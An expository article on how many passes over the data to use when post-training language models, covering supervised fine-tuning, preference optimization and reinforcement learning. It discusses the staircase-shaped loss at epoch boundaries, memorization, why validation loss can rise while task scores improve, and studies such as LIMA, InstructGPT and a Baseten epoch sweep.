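# How Many Passes over the Data: Multiple Epochs in Supervised Fine-Tuning, Reward Models, Preference Optimization and Reinforcement Learning

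## What does it mean to train on the same data more than once?

A pass, or epoch, is one complete run of a training algorithm through its data. Developers train a large language model in two phases. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across trillions of tokens of text. In post-training, developers train this base model further on much smaller datasets, so that it answers questions, follows instructions and works through problems. These datasets are expensive because people have to write or compare the answers, or another large model has to run for a long time to produce them. Developers therefore have good reason to train on them more than once. Whether extra passes help, and how many it takes before they do harm, depends on the kind of data and, more than one might expect, on how developers measure the result.

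Pretraining has mostly used a single pass over the data. Komatsuzaki (2019) argued in *One Epoch Is All You Need* that, because web text is easier to obtain than computation, it is better to gather more text and train on it once. At the time, published models were going through their text anywhere from 10 to over 100 times. People carried the one-pass default into post-training, where data is harder to collect.

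### The stages after pretraining

Post-training usually runs in three stages. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes these stages for InstructGPT, an early assistant model that OpenAI built on GPT-3. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a more recent version for a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI.

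In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which comes first, each item of data is a prompt with a full answer, and the model learns to reproduce the answer. For InstructGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who wrote most of the prompts and demonstrated good answers to them. The training set had 12,725 examples. The 7-billion-parameter reasoning model in the Olmo 3 family trained on 2,268,468 examples, and most of the answers are long worked solutions, called reasoning traces, that other models generated. SFT sets have kept growing, and *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), a post-training recipe from Amazon, used 9.01 million examples from 17 public datasets.

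A preference pair is two responses to one prompt, with a label marking which is better. OpenAI's contractors ranked four to nine responses to each of 33,207 prompts, which makes 6 to 36 pairs per prompt. OpenAI used the pairs to train a reward model, which gives any response a numerical score, through a loss that pushes the preferred response's score above the other's. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model on the pairs themselves, without a reward model. Ettinger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 with DPO on 200,000 pairs, without human judges. They took the "better" response from a 32-billion-parameter model and the "worse" one from a 0.6-billion-parameter model of the same family, assuming that the bigger model answers better overall.

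In reinforcement learning, the developer supplies prompts without answers to imitate. The model samples its own responses, something scores them, and training raises the probability of the responses that scored well. For InstructGPT, the reward model scored responses to 31,144 prompts from OpenAI's customers. When a program can check whether the final answer is correct, the method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Most of Olmo 3's 104,869 prompts are of this kind (mathematics, code, and instructions with checkable constraints). The rest are chat prompts, for which another language model grades the responses.

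| Stage | One item of data | InstructGPT (2022) | Olmo 3 Think 7B (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | A prompt and a full answer | 12,725 prompts, 16 passes | 2,268,468 examples, 2 passes |
| Preferences | A prompt, its responses and a judgment between them | 33,207 prompts, 1 pass (reward model) | 200,000 pairs, 1 pass (DPO) |
| Reinforcement learning | A prompt, often with a way to check the answer | 31,144 prompts, 256,000 sampled responses | 104,869 prompts |

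The number of passes can vary within the same training stage. OpenAI made 16 passes over the demonstrations when the fine-tuned model was the end product, but only 2 when the model went on to reinforcement learning, with some pretraining text mixed in.

### Updates, schedules and losses

A training algorithm updates the model as it goes through the data. For each batch of examples, it calculates how the error on that batch would change if each parameter moved slightly, then shifts all the parameters a small step in the direction that lowers the error. Each step is one gradient update, so the number of updates in a pass is the number of examples divided by the batch size. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026), a controlled study of the open model OLMo 2, reports 861,812 SFT examples in batches of 128, or 6,733 updates per pass. At batch size one, the same pass would take 861,812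 updates.

A training run doesn't have to stop at the end of a pass. In *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), the SFT model performed best after about 1.5 passes. Chang and colleagues ran three full passes (7,112 updates) but carried forward the model saved at update 3,799, about 1.6 passes in.

The learning rate sets how big each step is, and a learning-rate schedule changes it over the run. Chang and colleagues raised it over the first 100 updates (the warm-up) to 5 × 10⁻⁵, then let it fall along a cosine curve toward a tenth of that. Because of the schedule, a model saved after the first of ten passes is not equivalent to one trained for a single pass. The learning rate is still high when the first model is saved, whereas a run planned as a single pass would have finished its decay by then. Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026), in *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*,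 avoided this problem by training every combination of passes and examples separately from the base model, each with its own warm-up and decay.

The error that SFT reduces is the cross-entropy loss. For a prompt $q$ and an answer made of $n$ tokens, $a_1$ to $a_n$, it is

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p_\theta(a_i \mid q, a_1, \dots, a_{i-1}),$$

where $p_\theta(a_i \mid q, a_1, \dots, a_{i-1})$ is the probability that the model, with parameters $\theta$, gives to the answer's token number $i$ after the prompt and the answer tokens before it. Developers usually leave the prompt's own tokens out of the sum (they "mask" them), so the model trains on answering and not on writing questions. In the Rufus-Air data, masking leaves 27.0 billion of 44.5 billion tokens.

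Papers normally report the loss as an average over tokens. The average is about 0.69 if the model gives every correct token a probability of one half, and zero if it gives every correct token a probability of one. Training loss is this average on the training examples, and validation loss is the average on examples kept out of training. Kopiczko and colleagues set aside 1,000 examples for validation. Ouyang and colleagues split their prompts by user, so that no user's prompts were in both the training and validation sets.

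Komatsuzaki points out that the two losses are nearly the same during the first pass, because each batch is new to the model. From the second pass on, the training loss also reflects what the model has retained from earlier passes. In the Rufus-Air run, the training loss was 0.42 at the end of the first pass, dropped at each boundary between passes, and ended at 0.34. These losses correspond to geometric mean probabilities of about 66% and 71% for the correct token. The model's scores on mathematics, science and instruction-following benchmarks had levelled off within the first pass.

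Those benchmark scores are task scores, which measure the quality of the model's own outputs using an automatic check, a judge model or human raters. Validation loss measures the probability the model assigns to answers it did not generate. Overfitting means that results on the training data keep improving while a stated held-out measure gets worse. A run can overfit by validation loss while its task score is still rising, so any claim that a model "overfits after one epoch" needs to specify the measure.

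### What repeats

A second pass in SFT repeats each full answer, token for token, and answers vary widely in length. The demonstrations that InstructGPT's contractors wrote averaged 38 tokens, while Kopiczko and colleagues kept reasoning traces of up to 10,000 tokens. Each token in a trace is a separate training target that is repeated on the next pass.

Each additional epoch on preference data repeats the same pairs of responses and the same comparison labels. The loss depends on which response in a pair should rank higher, so each pair provides one binary training signal, however long the responses are.

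In reinforcement learning, the model samples new responses each time it returns to a prompt, so prompts can be reused without reusing responses. Response reuse means taking several gradient steps on the same sampled responses, while prompt reuse means returning to a prompt and sampling new ones. InstructGPT reused prompts but not responses. It sampled 256,000 responses over about 31,000 prompts, or about eight visits per prompt, and trained on each batch of responses for "a single inner epoch" before sampling new ones. Chang and colleagues, in the mathematics and science stage of their reinforcement learning, sampled 16 responses to each of 256 prompts and split the 4,096 responses across two updates of 2,048, so they also used each response once. "One epoch" in a description of reinforcement learning may therefore mean one pass over the responses but many over the prompts. Some developers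 count in steps instead. *WildTrace* (2026), which retrains the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model stage by stage, uses two passes for SFT, one for DPO, and 450 steps for reinforcement learning with eight responses per prompt.

A single pass over a dataset can still repeat prompts if the dataset contains duplicates. DAPO, a widely used set of mathematics prompts for reinforcement learning, lists each prompt 100 times, so one epoch over the original file is 100 passes over the prompts. The version in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026) has 17,391 prompts after duplicates are removed. SFT sets also repeat prompts, though fewer times. Many of Olmo 3's mathematics prompts come from a collection that includes each prompt 16 times, with different reasoning traces. This is closer to the fresh sampling of reinforcement learning than to a second pass, because only the prompt repeats.

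### Two experiments that look alike

A run of 128 passes over 400 examples at batch size one makes 128 × 400 = 51,200 gradient updates. To tell whether the repetition helped, we have to compare this run with another, and there are two natural candidates.

One comparison is with a shorter run on the same 400 examples, such as a single pass. It suits a developer who can't get more data. But the longer run makes 128 times as many updates (51,200 against 400), so a better score may come from the extra optimization and have little to do with repetition itself.

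The other candidate is a single pass over 51,200 different examples. This comparison fixes the total number of updates, which Kopiczko and colleagues call the update budget. A budget of 51,200 allows 1 pass over 51,200 examples, 4 over 12,800, 32 over 1,600 or 128 over 400. Training is equally long in every case, and only the number of different examples and how often they repeat change. The comparison suits someone who could get more data and wants to know whether it is worth the effort.

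Studies of both kinds report that "more epochs" help or hurt, and their results can seem contradictory to a reader who confuses the two kinds. The fixed-data sweep in *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses the same 5,000 examples throughout and varies the number of passes. Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, also fixed the data, but they measured the best number of passes instead of setting it in advance. They fine-tuned text models on Python code and stopped each run at its best held-out loss. On large datasets this took between 1 and 10 passes, generally fewer for larger models and for more data. The warm-up lasted 3,000 updates regardless of dataset size, and training on the smallest datasets ended before the warm-up did, so the best pass counts there partly reflect the warm-up schedule.

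Some contradictions are real, though, because experiments with the same fixed-budget design have reached opposite results. Komatsuzaki trained small language models from scratch for 65,000 updates, making either 10 passes over 45 million tokens or 1 pass over 450 million. The single-pass run matched the ten-pass run's best test loss after only about 20,000 updates. Kopiczko and colleagues started from pretrained models and tested them on competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions. They found that 128 passes over 400 traces beat one pass over 51,200 by 12 to 26 percentage points. The different starting points or the different measures could explain the disagreement. Kopiczko and colleagues also ran no more than 51,200 updates, so they did not test, say, eight passes over all 51,200 traces, which would take 409,600. A developer with that many traces and enough computing time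 can both use all of them and repeat them.

Batch size further complicates comparisons between papers. OpenAI trained InstructGPT for 16 passes, which came to about 6,400 updates for the smaller models, with batches of 32 examples, and about 25,500 for the 175-billion-parameter model, with batches of 8. Three passes over the 9 million Rufus-Air examples, in batches of 4,096 sequences, took 7,112 updates. The small InstructGPT runs and the Rufus-Air run therefore had similar numbers of updates, though the Rufus-Air dataset was about 700 times as large.

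## How fast does a model memorize its fine-tuning examples, and what does the loss show?

In the Rufus-Air run, the training loss dropped at every boundary between passes. Many people who fine-tune language models see the same staircase-shaped curve, in which the loss falls suddenly when a new pass begins and then stays nearly flat until the next one. Users of the Hugging Face developer forum asked about it early on. In *Why my training loss drops at epoch boundaries?*, dunalduck0, who was fine-tuning the open model GPT-J, noticed that the validation loss jumped up when the training loss dropped. In *Trainer's step loss always drops sharply after each epoch*, AndreaSottana described a drop at the start of each of ten passes, 1,932 updates apart.

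The curve looked like the result of a bug, because neural networks usually need many passes to learn any single example. An image classifier's loss typically falls gradually over ten or more passes, with no visible change at the start of each pass.

### The fast.ai experiments

*Can LLMs learn from a single example?* (Howard and Whitaker, 2023), an article on the machine-learning site fast.ai, reports a staircase-shaped loss curve. While preparing for a competition, Howard and Whitaker trained a model to answer five-option science questions written by a language model, making three passes over a large set of them. The loss fell from 0.8 to 0.5 at the end of the first pass and from 0.5 to under 0.2 at the end of the second, but hardly moved within the second and third passes. If the loss covers only the choice of answer, the model's typical probability for the right option rose from about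 45% to 61% and then to more than 82%.

They first looked for a bug, such as the common one where code keeps training the model while measuring validation loss. They and everyone who first told them of similar curves were using Hugging Face's Trainer library, but then a developer who had written his own training loop showed them the same shape. They also suspected LoRA, which leaves the original weights alone and trains a small set of added ones, but other people saw the staircase when they trained all the weights. These were reports from colleagues in a chat group, not controlled comparisons, but they make a single faulty program an unlikely cause.

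The remaining explanation was memorization, meaning that the model recognized questions it had seen only once or twice. To test this, Howard and Whitaker trained for two passes with the examples in the same order, varying the learning rate so that the model learned more from some examples than from others. In each pass they raised the learning rate over the first 10% of batches, then lowered it along a cosine curve. If a model remembers an example better after taking a larger step on it, the training loss in the second pass should be lower on examples that had a higher learning rate in the first.

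In the second pass, the training loss seemed to depend on the learning rate at which the model had first seen each batch. There was no sudden drop at the start, because the model had first seen those batches when the learning rate was close to zero. The loss fell sharply near the 10% mark, where the first-pass learning rate had peaked, and rose toward the end, on batches the model had first seen when the learning rate was low again. The drop alone would be weak evidence, since the second pass's own learning rate peaks at the same point. The late rise is harder to explain any other way, because a low learning rate shouldn't make the training loss worse. The validation loss got worse during the drop and recovered as the pass went on.

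In a further run they used one warm-up and one decay across three passes, and gave LoRA more capacity, which slowed learning. This time the validation loss didn't jump until the third pass, when the model also first became very confident on the training questions. Because they changed the schedule and the capacity together, we can't tell which one delayed the jump.

In a companion article, Weights & Biases' *Can LLMs Learn from a Single Example?*, Whitaker repeated the effect on a different task. He fine-tuned Meta's open 7-billion-parameter model, Llama 2, on 5,000 examples of coding instructions, with three passes in batches of eight. The steps appeared at both learning rates he tried. The validation loss worsened almost as soon as the data began to repeat at the higher rate, but not until the third pass at the lower rate. When he made the learning rate peak in the middle of each pass,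 the loss on later passes was lowest in the middle.

Whitaker's most useful comparison kept the learning rate constant and set three passes over 5,000 examples against one pass over 15,000. Both runs make 1,875 updates, but the single-pass run had no sudden drops in loss, so the drops come from repeating data rather than from longer training alone. Whitaker also warns that a learning rate that decays steadily to zero, the default in the Hugging Face software, can smooth the drops away, so a smooth loss curve doesn't rule out memorization.

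Howard and Whitaker conjecture, but didn't test, that a model could learn this fast because pretraining may leave it in a region where the loss changes smoothly as the weights move. Gradients from different batches would then agree, and Adam, the optimizer they used, takes larger effective steps when gradients are consistent.

### Could the optimizer be responsible?

Liu and Ma (2024) offer a partly different explanation in *The Epochal Sawtooth Phenomenon*. They trained small versions of BERT, an older kind of language model that fills in masked words, from scratch on Wikipedia text. The loss fell at the start of each pass and then climbed until the end, more like a sawtooth than a staircase. The pattern almost disappeared when they used the same data order for every pass, and disappeared completely when they drew each batch at random from the whole dataset.

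Liu and Ma's explanation starts with momentum, the running average of recent gradients that Adam uses to update the weights. When the software reshuffles the data between passes, a few examples from the end of one pass return at the start of the next, while their gradients are still in the average. Adam then takes large, well-aimed steps on the first few batches, so the model fits them better than the rest. Adam also divides each step by a running average of squared gradients, and the sawtooth grew sharper when they shortened that average. It was also stronger in larger models. Liu and Ma conclude that the pattern doesn't necessarily indicate overfitting.

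This probably accounts for the climb within a pass, but not for the size of the drops in fine-tuning. By Liu and Ma's formula, two batches of size $B$ on opposite sides of a boundary between passes share $B^2/N$ examples on average, where $N$ is the size of the dataset. With Whitaker's batches of 8 and 5,000 examples, that is one shared example for every 78 pairs of batches. The training loss in Howard and Whitaker's two-pass run also dropped sharply without reshuffling.

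Liu and Ma say they can't fully explain why random drawing removes the sawtooth. Memorization would explain it simply. If repeats arrive at random throughout the run, the batches never switch all at once from new examples to old ones, so the loss curve would be smooth even if the model remembered just as much. Liu and Ma's second demonstration doesn't separate the two accounts either. They reproduced the sawtooth on 10,000 simple quadratic functions, each depending on one of 10,000 variables. Fitting one of these functions barely helps to fit the others, so the problem is close to pure memorization.

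*Reawakening knowledge* (2024) fine-tuned Pythia-1B, an open model built for studying training, on documents repeated in the same order each epoch. The loss on a document rose after its turn, then started falling again before the document came back. Some of the low loss on a repeated example may therefore come from training on the examples just before it, so a fixed-order run is an imperfect measure of what the model retains from one exposure.

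### Recognizing an example and reciting it

A model can give a familiar answer a high probability without being able to reproduce it from memory. Slack and Al Moubayed (2025) tested for exact reproduction in *Early Detection and Reduction of Memorisation for Domain Adaptation and Instruction Tuning*. They counted a training example as memorized only if the fine-tuned model, given 12 to 20 tokens from it and always choosing the most probable next token, reproduced the following 20 exactly. They fine-tuned models of 1.4 to 70 billion parameters for up to eight passes on at most 5,000 examples. Memorization rose steeply in the first few passes, often well before the validation loss or the task score reached its best value.

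The models memorized quickly, but exact recall still built up over repeated passes. Examples that a model would recite after the next pass generally already shared many more sequences of four to six tokens with its output than did examples it never memorized.

Some of that recall could come from pretraining, since public datasets circulate widely. *FictionalQA* (2025) controls for this by using invented documents. Before fine-tuning, models completed almost none of them word for word. During fine-tuning, they rapidly memorized the training documents but never learned to complete the held-out ones, while the validation loss fell and then rose.

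*TRAP* (2026), a study of privacy in fine-tuning, found that Pythia models of 70 million to 1 billion parameters kept memorizing their examples after validation loss reached its minimum. Memorization levelled off only after roughly ten times as many epochs as gave the best validation loss. *TRAP* interprets this as the model first learning what its examples have in common and only then, if training continues, fitting what is particular to each. Stopping at the epoch with the best validation loss prevents much of the memorization, but not all.

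*Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) traced individual sequences through the pretraining of the Pythia models and found that updates on other text made the models forget sequences they had begun to memorize, which is why those sequences needed many duplicates. A fine-tuning set of a few thousand similar examples contains far less unrelated text to cause such forgetting, which may partly explain why memorization looks so much faster in fine-tuning.

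### Why validation loss can rise while outputs improve

In Howard and Whitaker's three-pass run, the validation loss got worse in the last pass, but the competition's metric kept improving. That metric gives credit for ranking the right option among the top three, regardless of the model's confidence. A small calculation shows how the loss can worsen while the metric improves.

Early in training, a model might give each correct token in a ten-token held-out answer a probability of 0.5. After more passes over the data, it might give nine of them 0.95 and the tenth only 0.0001.

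| | Earlier | After more passes |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of each of nine tokens | 0.5 | 0.95 |
| Probability of the tenth token | 0.5 | 0.0001 |
| Mean loss | 0.69 | 0.97 |
| Chance of sampling all nine correctly | 0.2% | 63% |

The mean loss has risen by 40%, so a developer who stops at the lowest validation loss would reject the later model. One token contributes 9.21 of the total loss of 9.67. A token's loss is the negative logarithm of its probability. A model can therefore lower its loss by at most 0.69 on a token it already gives a probability of 0.5, while the loss from a confident mistake has no upper limit. In this example, the mean loss gets worse only if the tenth token's probability falls below about 0.0015. At 0.01, the mean loss would have improved to 0.51.

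Whether the later model is better depends on the tenth token. If the model would write "so" where the reference answer has "therefore", the difference is harmless. If the token is the last digit of the result, the model has become confidently wrong, but the loss is the same as in the first case.

The validation loss scores text that someone else wrote. In use, a model continues from its own words and never has to produce the reference. A mathematics problem usually has several valid solutions, and the reference contains one of them. Ruan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Over-Memorization in Finetuning LLMs for Reasoning Tasks*, explain how repeated passes drive the others out. Let $z_t(j)$ be the model's raw score for token $j$ at position $t$, $p_t(j)$ the probability it gives that token, and $y_t$ the token in the reference. The gradient of the loss is

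$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_t(j)} = p_t(j) - \mathbf{1}\{j = y_t\},$$

where the last term is 1 for the reference token and 0 for every other. Training moves scores against the gradient, so each update raises the reference token and lowers all the alternatives, good or bad. If the model gives "therefore" 0.6 and "so" 0.4, and the reference has "therefore", the update pushes the first up and the second down equally hard. After many passes "so" becomes nearly impossible, although it was never a mistake.

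Training can make a model more confident on validation examples as well as training examples, because the same weights compute the predictions for both. A change that makes the model more confident on one set of questions tends to make it more confident on similar ones. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) measured this effect and found that the average log-probability rose from pass to pass on most outputs, whether or not the outputs had improved. *Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models on Human Demonstrations* likewise found that the entropy of a model's predictions, a measure of how spread out its probabilities are, kept falling through training. In that study, the validation loss rose but the quality of the outputs did not fall.

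A model can become more confident and more accurate at the same time. *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* (2025) pretrained a 1-billion-parameter model for 64 passes over 1.5 billion tokens and tracked its loss on the right and wrong options of multiple-choice questions. Both losses eventually rose, but the loss on wrong options rose faster, so the gap between them kept widening. Since the model picks the option with the lowest loss, its accuracy could improve while its loss got worse. The experiment covered only pretraining, so it supports this explanation but doesn't show how many passes suit fine-tuning.

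Ruan and colleagues observed the same split in fine-tuning. They report perplexity, which is the exponential of the mean loss (2.0 and 2.6 in the ten-token example). Over ten passes on 10,000 coding examples, perplexity on the HumanEval programming benchmark rose from 1.66 to 4.08, while the share of problems the model solved rose from 37.8% to 50.6%. Their result on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, is less persuasive. Perplexity rose from 4.8 to 40.5 and accuracy ended at 25%, which is what random guessing among the four options would achieve.

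Validation loss and task success can diverge for another reason in agents, which act over several turns. The validation loss scores the next action after a history that a teacher model produced, whereas a deployed agent acts on its own history, including its mistakes. In *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* (2026), agents that answered questions by searching Wikipedia reached their lowest validation loss after about one pass and their best success rate in the third pass or later. Choosing models by loss would have lowered their success rates by 2.1 to 6.7 percentage points. *Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agents* (2026) fine-tuned for 50 passes on simulated household tasks and also found that success kept improving long after the loss started to rise, with an occasional sharp drop late in training.

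### When a rising loss is bad news

A rising loss is a direct warning for applications that use the probabilities themselves, for example to send doubtful answers to a human reviewer. Ruan and colleagues found that a model did about equally well on grade-school mathematics after three passes (75.6%) and after ten (76.4%). They then grouped the answers by confidence and measured the gap between each group's average confidence and its accuracy. The average gap grew from 0.145 to 0.204, and after ten passes most answers had a confidence above 0.9. A reviewer who checked only the low-confidence answers would see few of the errors.

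Narrow training data is a second case, because a good score on similar test questions can hide the harm. Ruan and colleagues trained on one family of mathematics problems and compared the model with the lowest validation perplexity, from the second pass, with the model with the highest validation accuracy, from the ninth. The later model was 1.3 points better on benchmarks close to the training data and 2.7 points worse on other mathematics and science benchmarks. With a variant of LoRA called PiSSA, though, the earlier model was about 3 points worse on the close benchmarks and no better on the others. A rising validation loss is therefore a reason to test on different problems, but it doesn't settle by itself which model is better.

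The third is wrong labels. If one training answer in ten is wrong, the errors share no pattern, so a model can fit them only by memorizing each one. *TRAP* built an extreme version by mixing in questions about an applicant's favorite number, a random four-digit figure that appeared nowhere in the text. If models learn shared patterns first, as that study suggests, a model learns most of what is right in a noisy dataset during the early passes and increasingly learns to reproduce its mistakes during the later ones.

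The reasons to distrust validation loss apply only partly to classifiers. *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) cites evidence from smaller classifiers that favors choosing models by loss. A classifier outputs the label itself, so the loss scores what the model will produce. Differences in wording therefore can't distort the loss, though overconfidence still can, as it did on the science questions.

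## How many passes suit instruction tuning on a small curated set?

Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI trained InstructGPT's supervised models for 16 passes, although validation loss got worse after the first. They continued because the models' outputs were still getting higher scores from a reward model and higher ratings from people. They chose the final model by its reward-model score on validation prompts.

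That choice only makes sense if the reward model's scores match people's preferences. Ouyang and colleagues tested this by splitting their labelers into five groups and training reward models on the comparisons from four groups at a time. The reward models predicted the fifth group's preferences 69.6% of the time. Two labelers agreed 72.6% of the time, so a reward model matched a new labeler's preferences nearly as often as another labeler did. OpenAI also used dropout, which randomly blanks out part of the signal inside the network at each update (here 20%). Dropout makes exact memorization harder, which may be one reason the extra passes did so little harm.

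### A thousand examples and fifteen passes

The best-known example of many passes over a small set came a year later. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *LIMA*, fine-tuned Meta's 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 1,000 prompts with answers, totaling about 750,000 tokens. They took 400 examples from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, 200 from wikiHow, 150 short stories from Reddit and 50 from an existing collection of language tasks, and wrote the other 200 themselves. They wanted the prompts to vary as much as possible and the answers to share one style.

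Crowd workers compared LIMA's answers to 300 test prompts with those of the leading assistants of April 2023. They rated LIMA's answer as equal or better in 43% of comparisons with GPT-4 and 65% with DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with human feedback. LIMA also usually beat a model of the same size that Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned on 52,000 examples.

The run lasted 15 passes, but Zhou and colleagues didn't use the final model. They found that lower perplexity on held-out text didn't mean better answers, so they read the model's answers to 50 development prompts and picked a checkpoint from between the fifth and tenth passes. They also measured perplexity on 2,000 held-out Stack Exchange examples and had ChatGPT rate the helpfulness of the model's answers on a six-point scale. Both perplexity and helpfulness rose during training.

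LIMA is well known, but it provides limited evidence about how many passes to use. The learning rate fell linearly from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁶ over 15 passes, so it was between 7 × 10⁻⁶ and 4 × 10⁻⁶ when the chosen checkpoints were saved. Separate runs that completed this decay in five or ten passes might have produced different models. The 50 development prompts also came from the same group of people who wrote 200 of the training prompts, so choosing checkpoints with them may have favored a model that had closely learned that group's style.

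### Separate runs of one, two, four and eight passes

Researchers at Baseten, a company that tunes models for business customers, ran a more careful test in *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*. They trained a separate model for 1, 2, 4 and 8 passes, each with its own warm-up and decay. They trained the 8-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3 and Llama 3.1 with both full fine-tuning and LoRA, and also included a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters.

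Each run used 5,000 examples from one of four customer tasks, labeled security, leasing, support and docs. The researchers worked with each customer to define a score for the task, and GPT-5.5 applied it to 200 test outputs per model. The support score is the share of outputs that follow the instructions, and the leasing score is the share without a critical error. The docs score is a grade for markup and writing, and the security score measures how well the model's findings match a reference list.

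In every combination of 8-billion-parameter model, tuning method and task, the validation loss was lowest by about the second pass. It then rose until the eighth, by 40% to 120% on the harder tasks. The 1.7-billion-parameter model overfit more, and its loss climbed more steeply after an early minimum. The Baseten researchers suggest that a smaller model uses up the data sooner. Hernandez and colleagues' experiments on Python code seem to conflict with this, since their larger models generally reached their best loss in fewer passes. But both findings could be right, because how soon the loss reaches its minimum is different from how steeply it climbs afterwards.

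The judged task score did not fall as the loss got worse, but the researchers give two accounts of whether it improved. When they present the sweep, they write that the score "holds or rises" through eight passes and that the judge rates the eight-pass model at least as good as the earlier ones. In their introduction and conclusion, they write that the score does not improve past about two passes. A roughly flat score with gains in some combinations would fit most of what they report. The difference matters to a developer deciding whether to run six more passes, because only a rising score would justify them.

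Validation loss was still useful for choosing other training settings. When the researchers trained for one pass and varied the learning rate and batch size, models with lower loss generally got higher scores from the judge (rank correlations between −0.38 and −0.88 within each model and tuning method). So a developer can reasonably use loss to pick a learning rate but needs another measure to pick the number of passes.

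#### The cost in general instruction-following

The clearest argument against eight passes comes from IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit. Scores fell with more passes in about half of the combinations, most steeply on tasks that depend heavily on instructions. After full fine-tuning on the support task, Qwen3-8B scored 0.73 on IFEval with two passes and 0.34 with eight. LoRA didn't prevent the decline, although it matched or beat full fine-tuning on the tasks themselves. On the tasks that extract information, IFEval scores started low and stayed flat.

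The Baseten researchers conclude that most of the damage comes from fine-tuning at all, since the untuned 8-billion-parameter model scores 0.78 and even two passes lower the score considerably. But in their most striking example, the support model, most of the damage came from the extra passes. It lost about 0.05 in its first two passes and 0.39 in the next six.

They also checked whether the learning-rate schedule was responsible by training Qwen3-8B on the support task for eight passes, once at a constant learning rate and once with a decaying one. The two runs ended with almost the same validation loss (0.13 and 0.14), but the constant-rate model scored 0.15 on IFEval against 0.39 for the other, and did worse on the support task too. Part of the harm from a long run therefore seems to come from taking large steps for a long time, and a final phase of small steps seems to reduce it. This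 was a single pair of runs, and the researchers treat the result as indicative only.

How much the decline matters depends on how the model will be used. Some decline in general instruction-following is acceptable if the model does one job under fixed instructions, but it could make the model useless if the customer might rewrite the instructions after deployment. The Baseten researchers therefore recommend choosing the number of passes by how much general ability declines, since in their runs neither the loss nor the task score gave a good reason to stop at a particular point.

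#### A judge that had already approved the answers

The Baseten researchers point out that their judged scores are limited because the judge applied the same criteria used to make the training data. For each training example, a model drafted an output, an evaluator graded it against those criteria and explained what was wrong, and the model revised it until it passed. Extra passes train a model to imitate more closely answers that the judge would already accept, so it would be surprising if they lowered the score much. The researchers use IFEval as a check partly for this reason.

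Making the data this way also removes most wrong and contradictory answers, which models tend to memorize in later passes. A model trained on noisier data might not keep its task score through eight passes, and the Baseten study doesn't show whether it would.

### Fresh examples against repeated ones

The loss may start to rise after two passes over 5,000 examples. The Baseten researchers tested whether a larger set would support more passes, using LoRA on both 8-billion-parameter models and three of the tasks, leaving out support. They trained on 10,000 and 15,000 examples for one, two and four passes.

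Twelve comparisons kept the number of updates fixed, for example by comparing two passes over 5,000 examples with one pass over 10,000. The larger set gave a lower validation loss in all twelve, by 16% on average. Going from 10,000 to 15,000 examples also lowered the loss in all 18 comparisons, by 5.9% on average, but these can't have had equal numbers of updates. The runs on 10,000 examples processed 10,000, 20,000 or 40,000 in total, while the runs on 15,000 processed 15,000, 30,000 or 60,000. These comparisons presumably matched the number of passes instead, which gave the larger set 50% more updates as well as more data.

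More data barely changed the best number of passes. In all twelve loss curves for the larger sets, four passes gave a higher loss than the better of one and two passes. In five of the six combinations of model and task, the lowest loss came from two passes over the largest set, which had 15,000 examples. By contrast, Kopiczko and colleagues found that for long reasoning traces, many passes over a few examples worked better than fewer passes over more examples, even with the number of updates fixed.

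The Baseten comparison's weakness is its reliance on validation loss, which stopped tracking judged quality as the number of passes grew. The researchers also scored outputs from the larger-data runs, but on only 50 task examples and 50 IFEval prompts per model. With 50 examples, a pass rate near one half has a standard error of about 0.07, so the task scores were too noisy to settle the question, and some peaked at four passes. IFEval scores were more consistent, dropping from one pass to four in ten of twelve cases, by 0.15 on average. The evidence that fresh examples lower the loss is strong, but whether they make the model better at its task remains open.

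Zhou and colleagues did measure judged quality as they added data, and got a different answer. When they fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter models on up to 16 times as many Stack Exchange examples, with other settings unchanged, ChatGPT rated the models' responses no higher. They explain this with the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model gains nearly all of its knowledge in pretraining and that fine-tuning mostly teaches it which style and format to use. If they are right, another thousand examples in the same style would teach it little.

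LIMA's 1,000 training examples were all single exchanges, and the model often lost track in longer conversations. When Zhou and colleagues added 30 dialogues and retrained it, the share of excellent responses in ten test conversations rose from 45.2% to 76.1%, and failures fell from 15 in 42 turns to 1 in 46. They didn't test whether more passes over the original set would have helped, but repeating single exchanges seems unlikely to teach a model to hold a conversation.

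### Tasks that reward many more passes

Fauber (2024), in *Pretrained Generative Language Models as General Learning Frameworks for Sequence-Based Tasks*, found gains from far more passes than Baseten did. He fine-tuned OPT-125M, an open model with 125 million parameters, to translate molecules from SMILES, a text code for chemical structures, into their systematic chemical names. With 100,000 examples, the share of names that exactly matched the reference rose until about 40 passes. The similarity between the model's answers and the reference, a looser measure, levelled off after 20 to 30 passes. Fauber reports no decline in either measure after it levelled off.

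The most important difference between this experiment and InstructGPT or LIMA is that the model had to learn a new skill. None of the 11 pretrained models that Fauber tested, including one with 70 billion parameters, produced a single exact match before fine-tuning. If LIMA's fine-tuning mainly brought out abilities that the model already had, a few hundred updates could be enough. A tiny model plausibly takes far longer to learn the rules of chemical naming from scratch.

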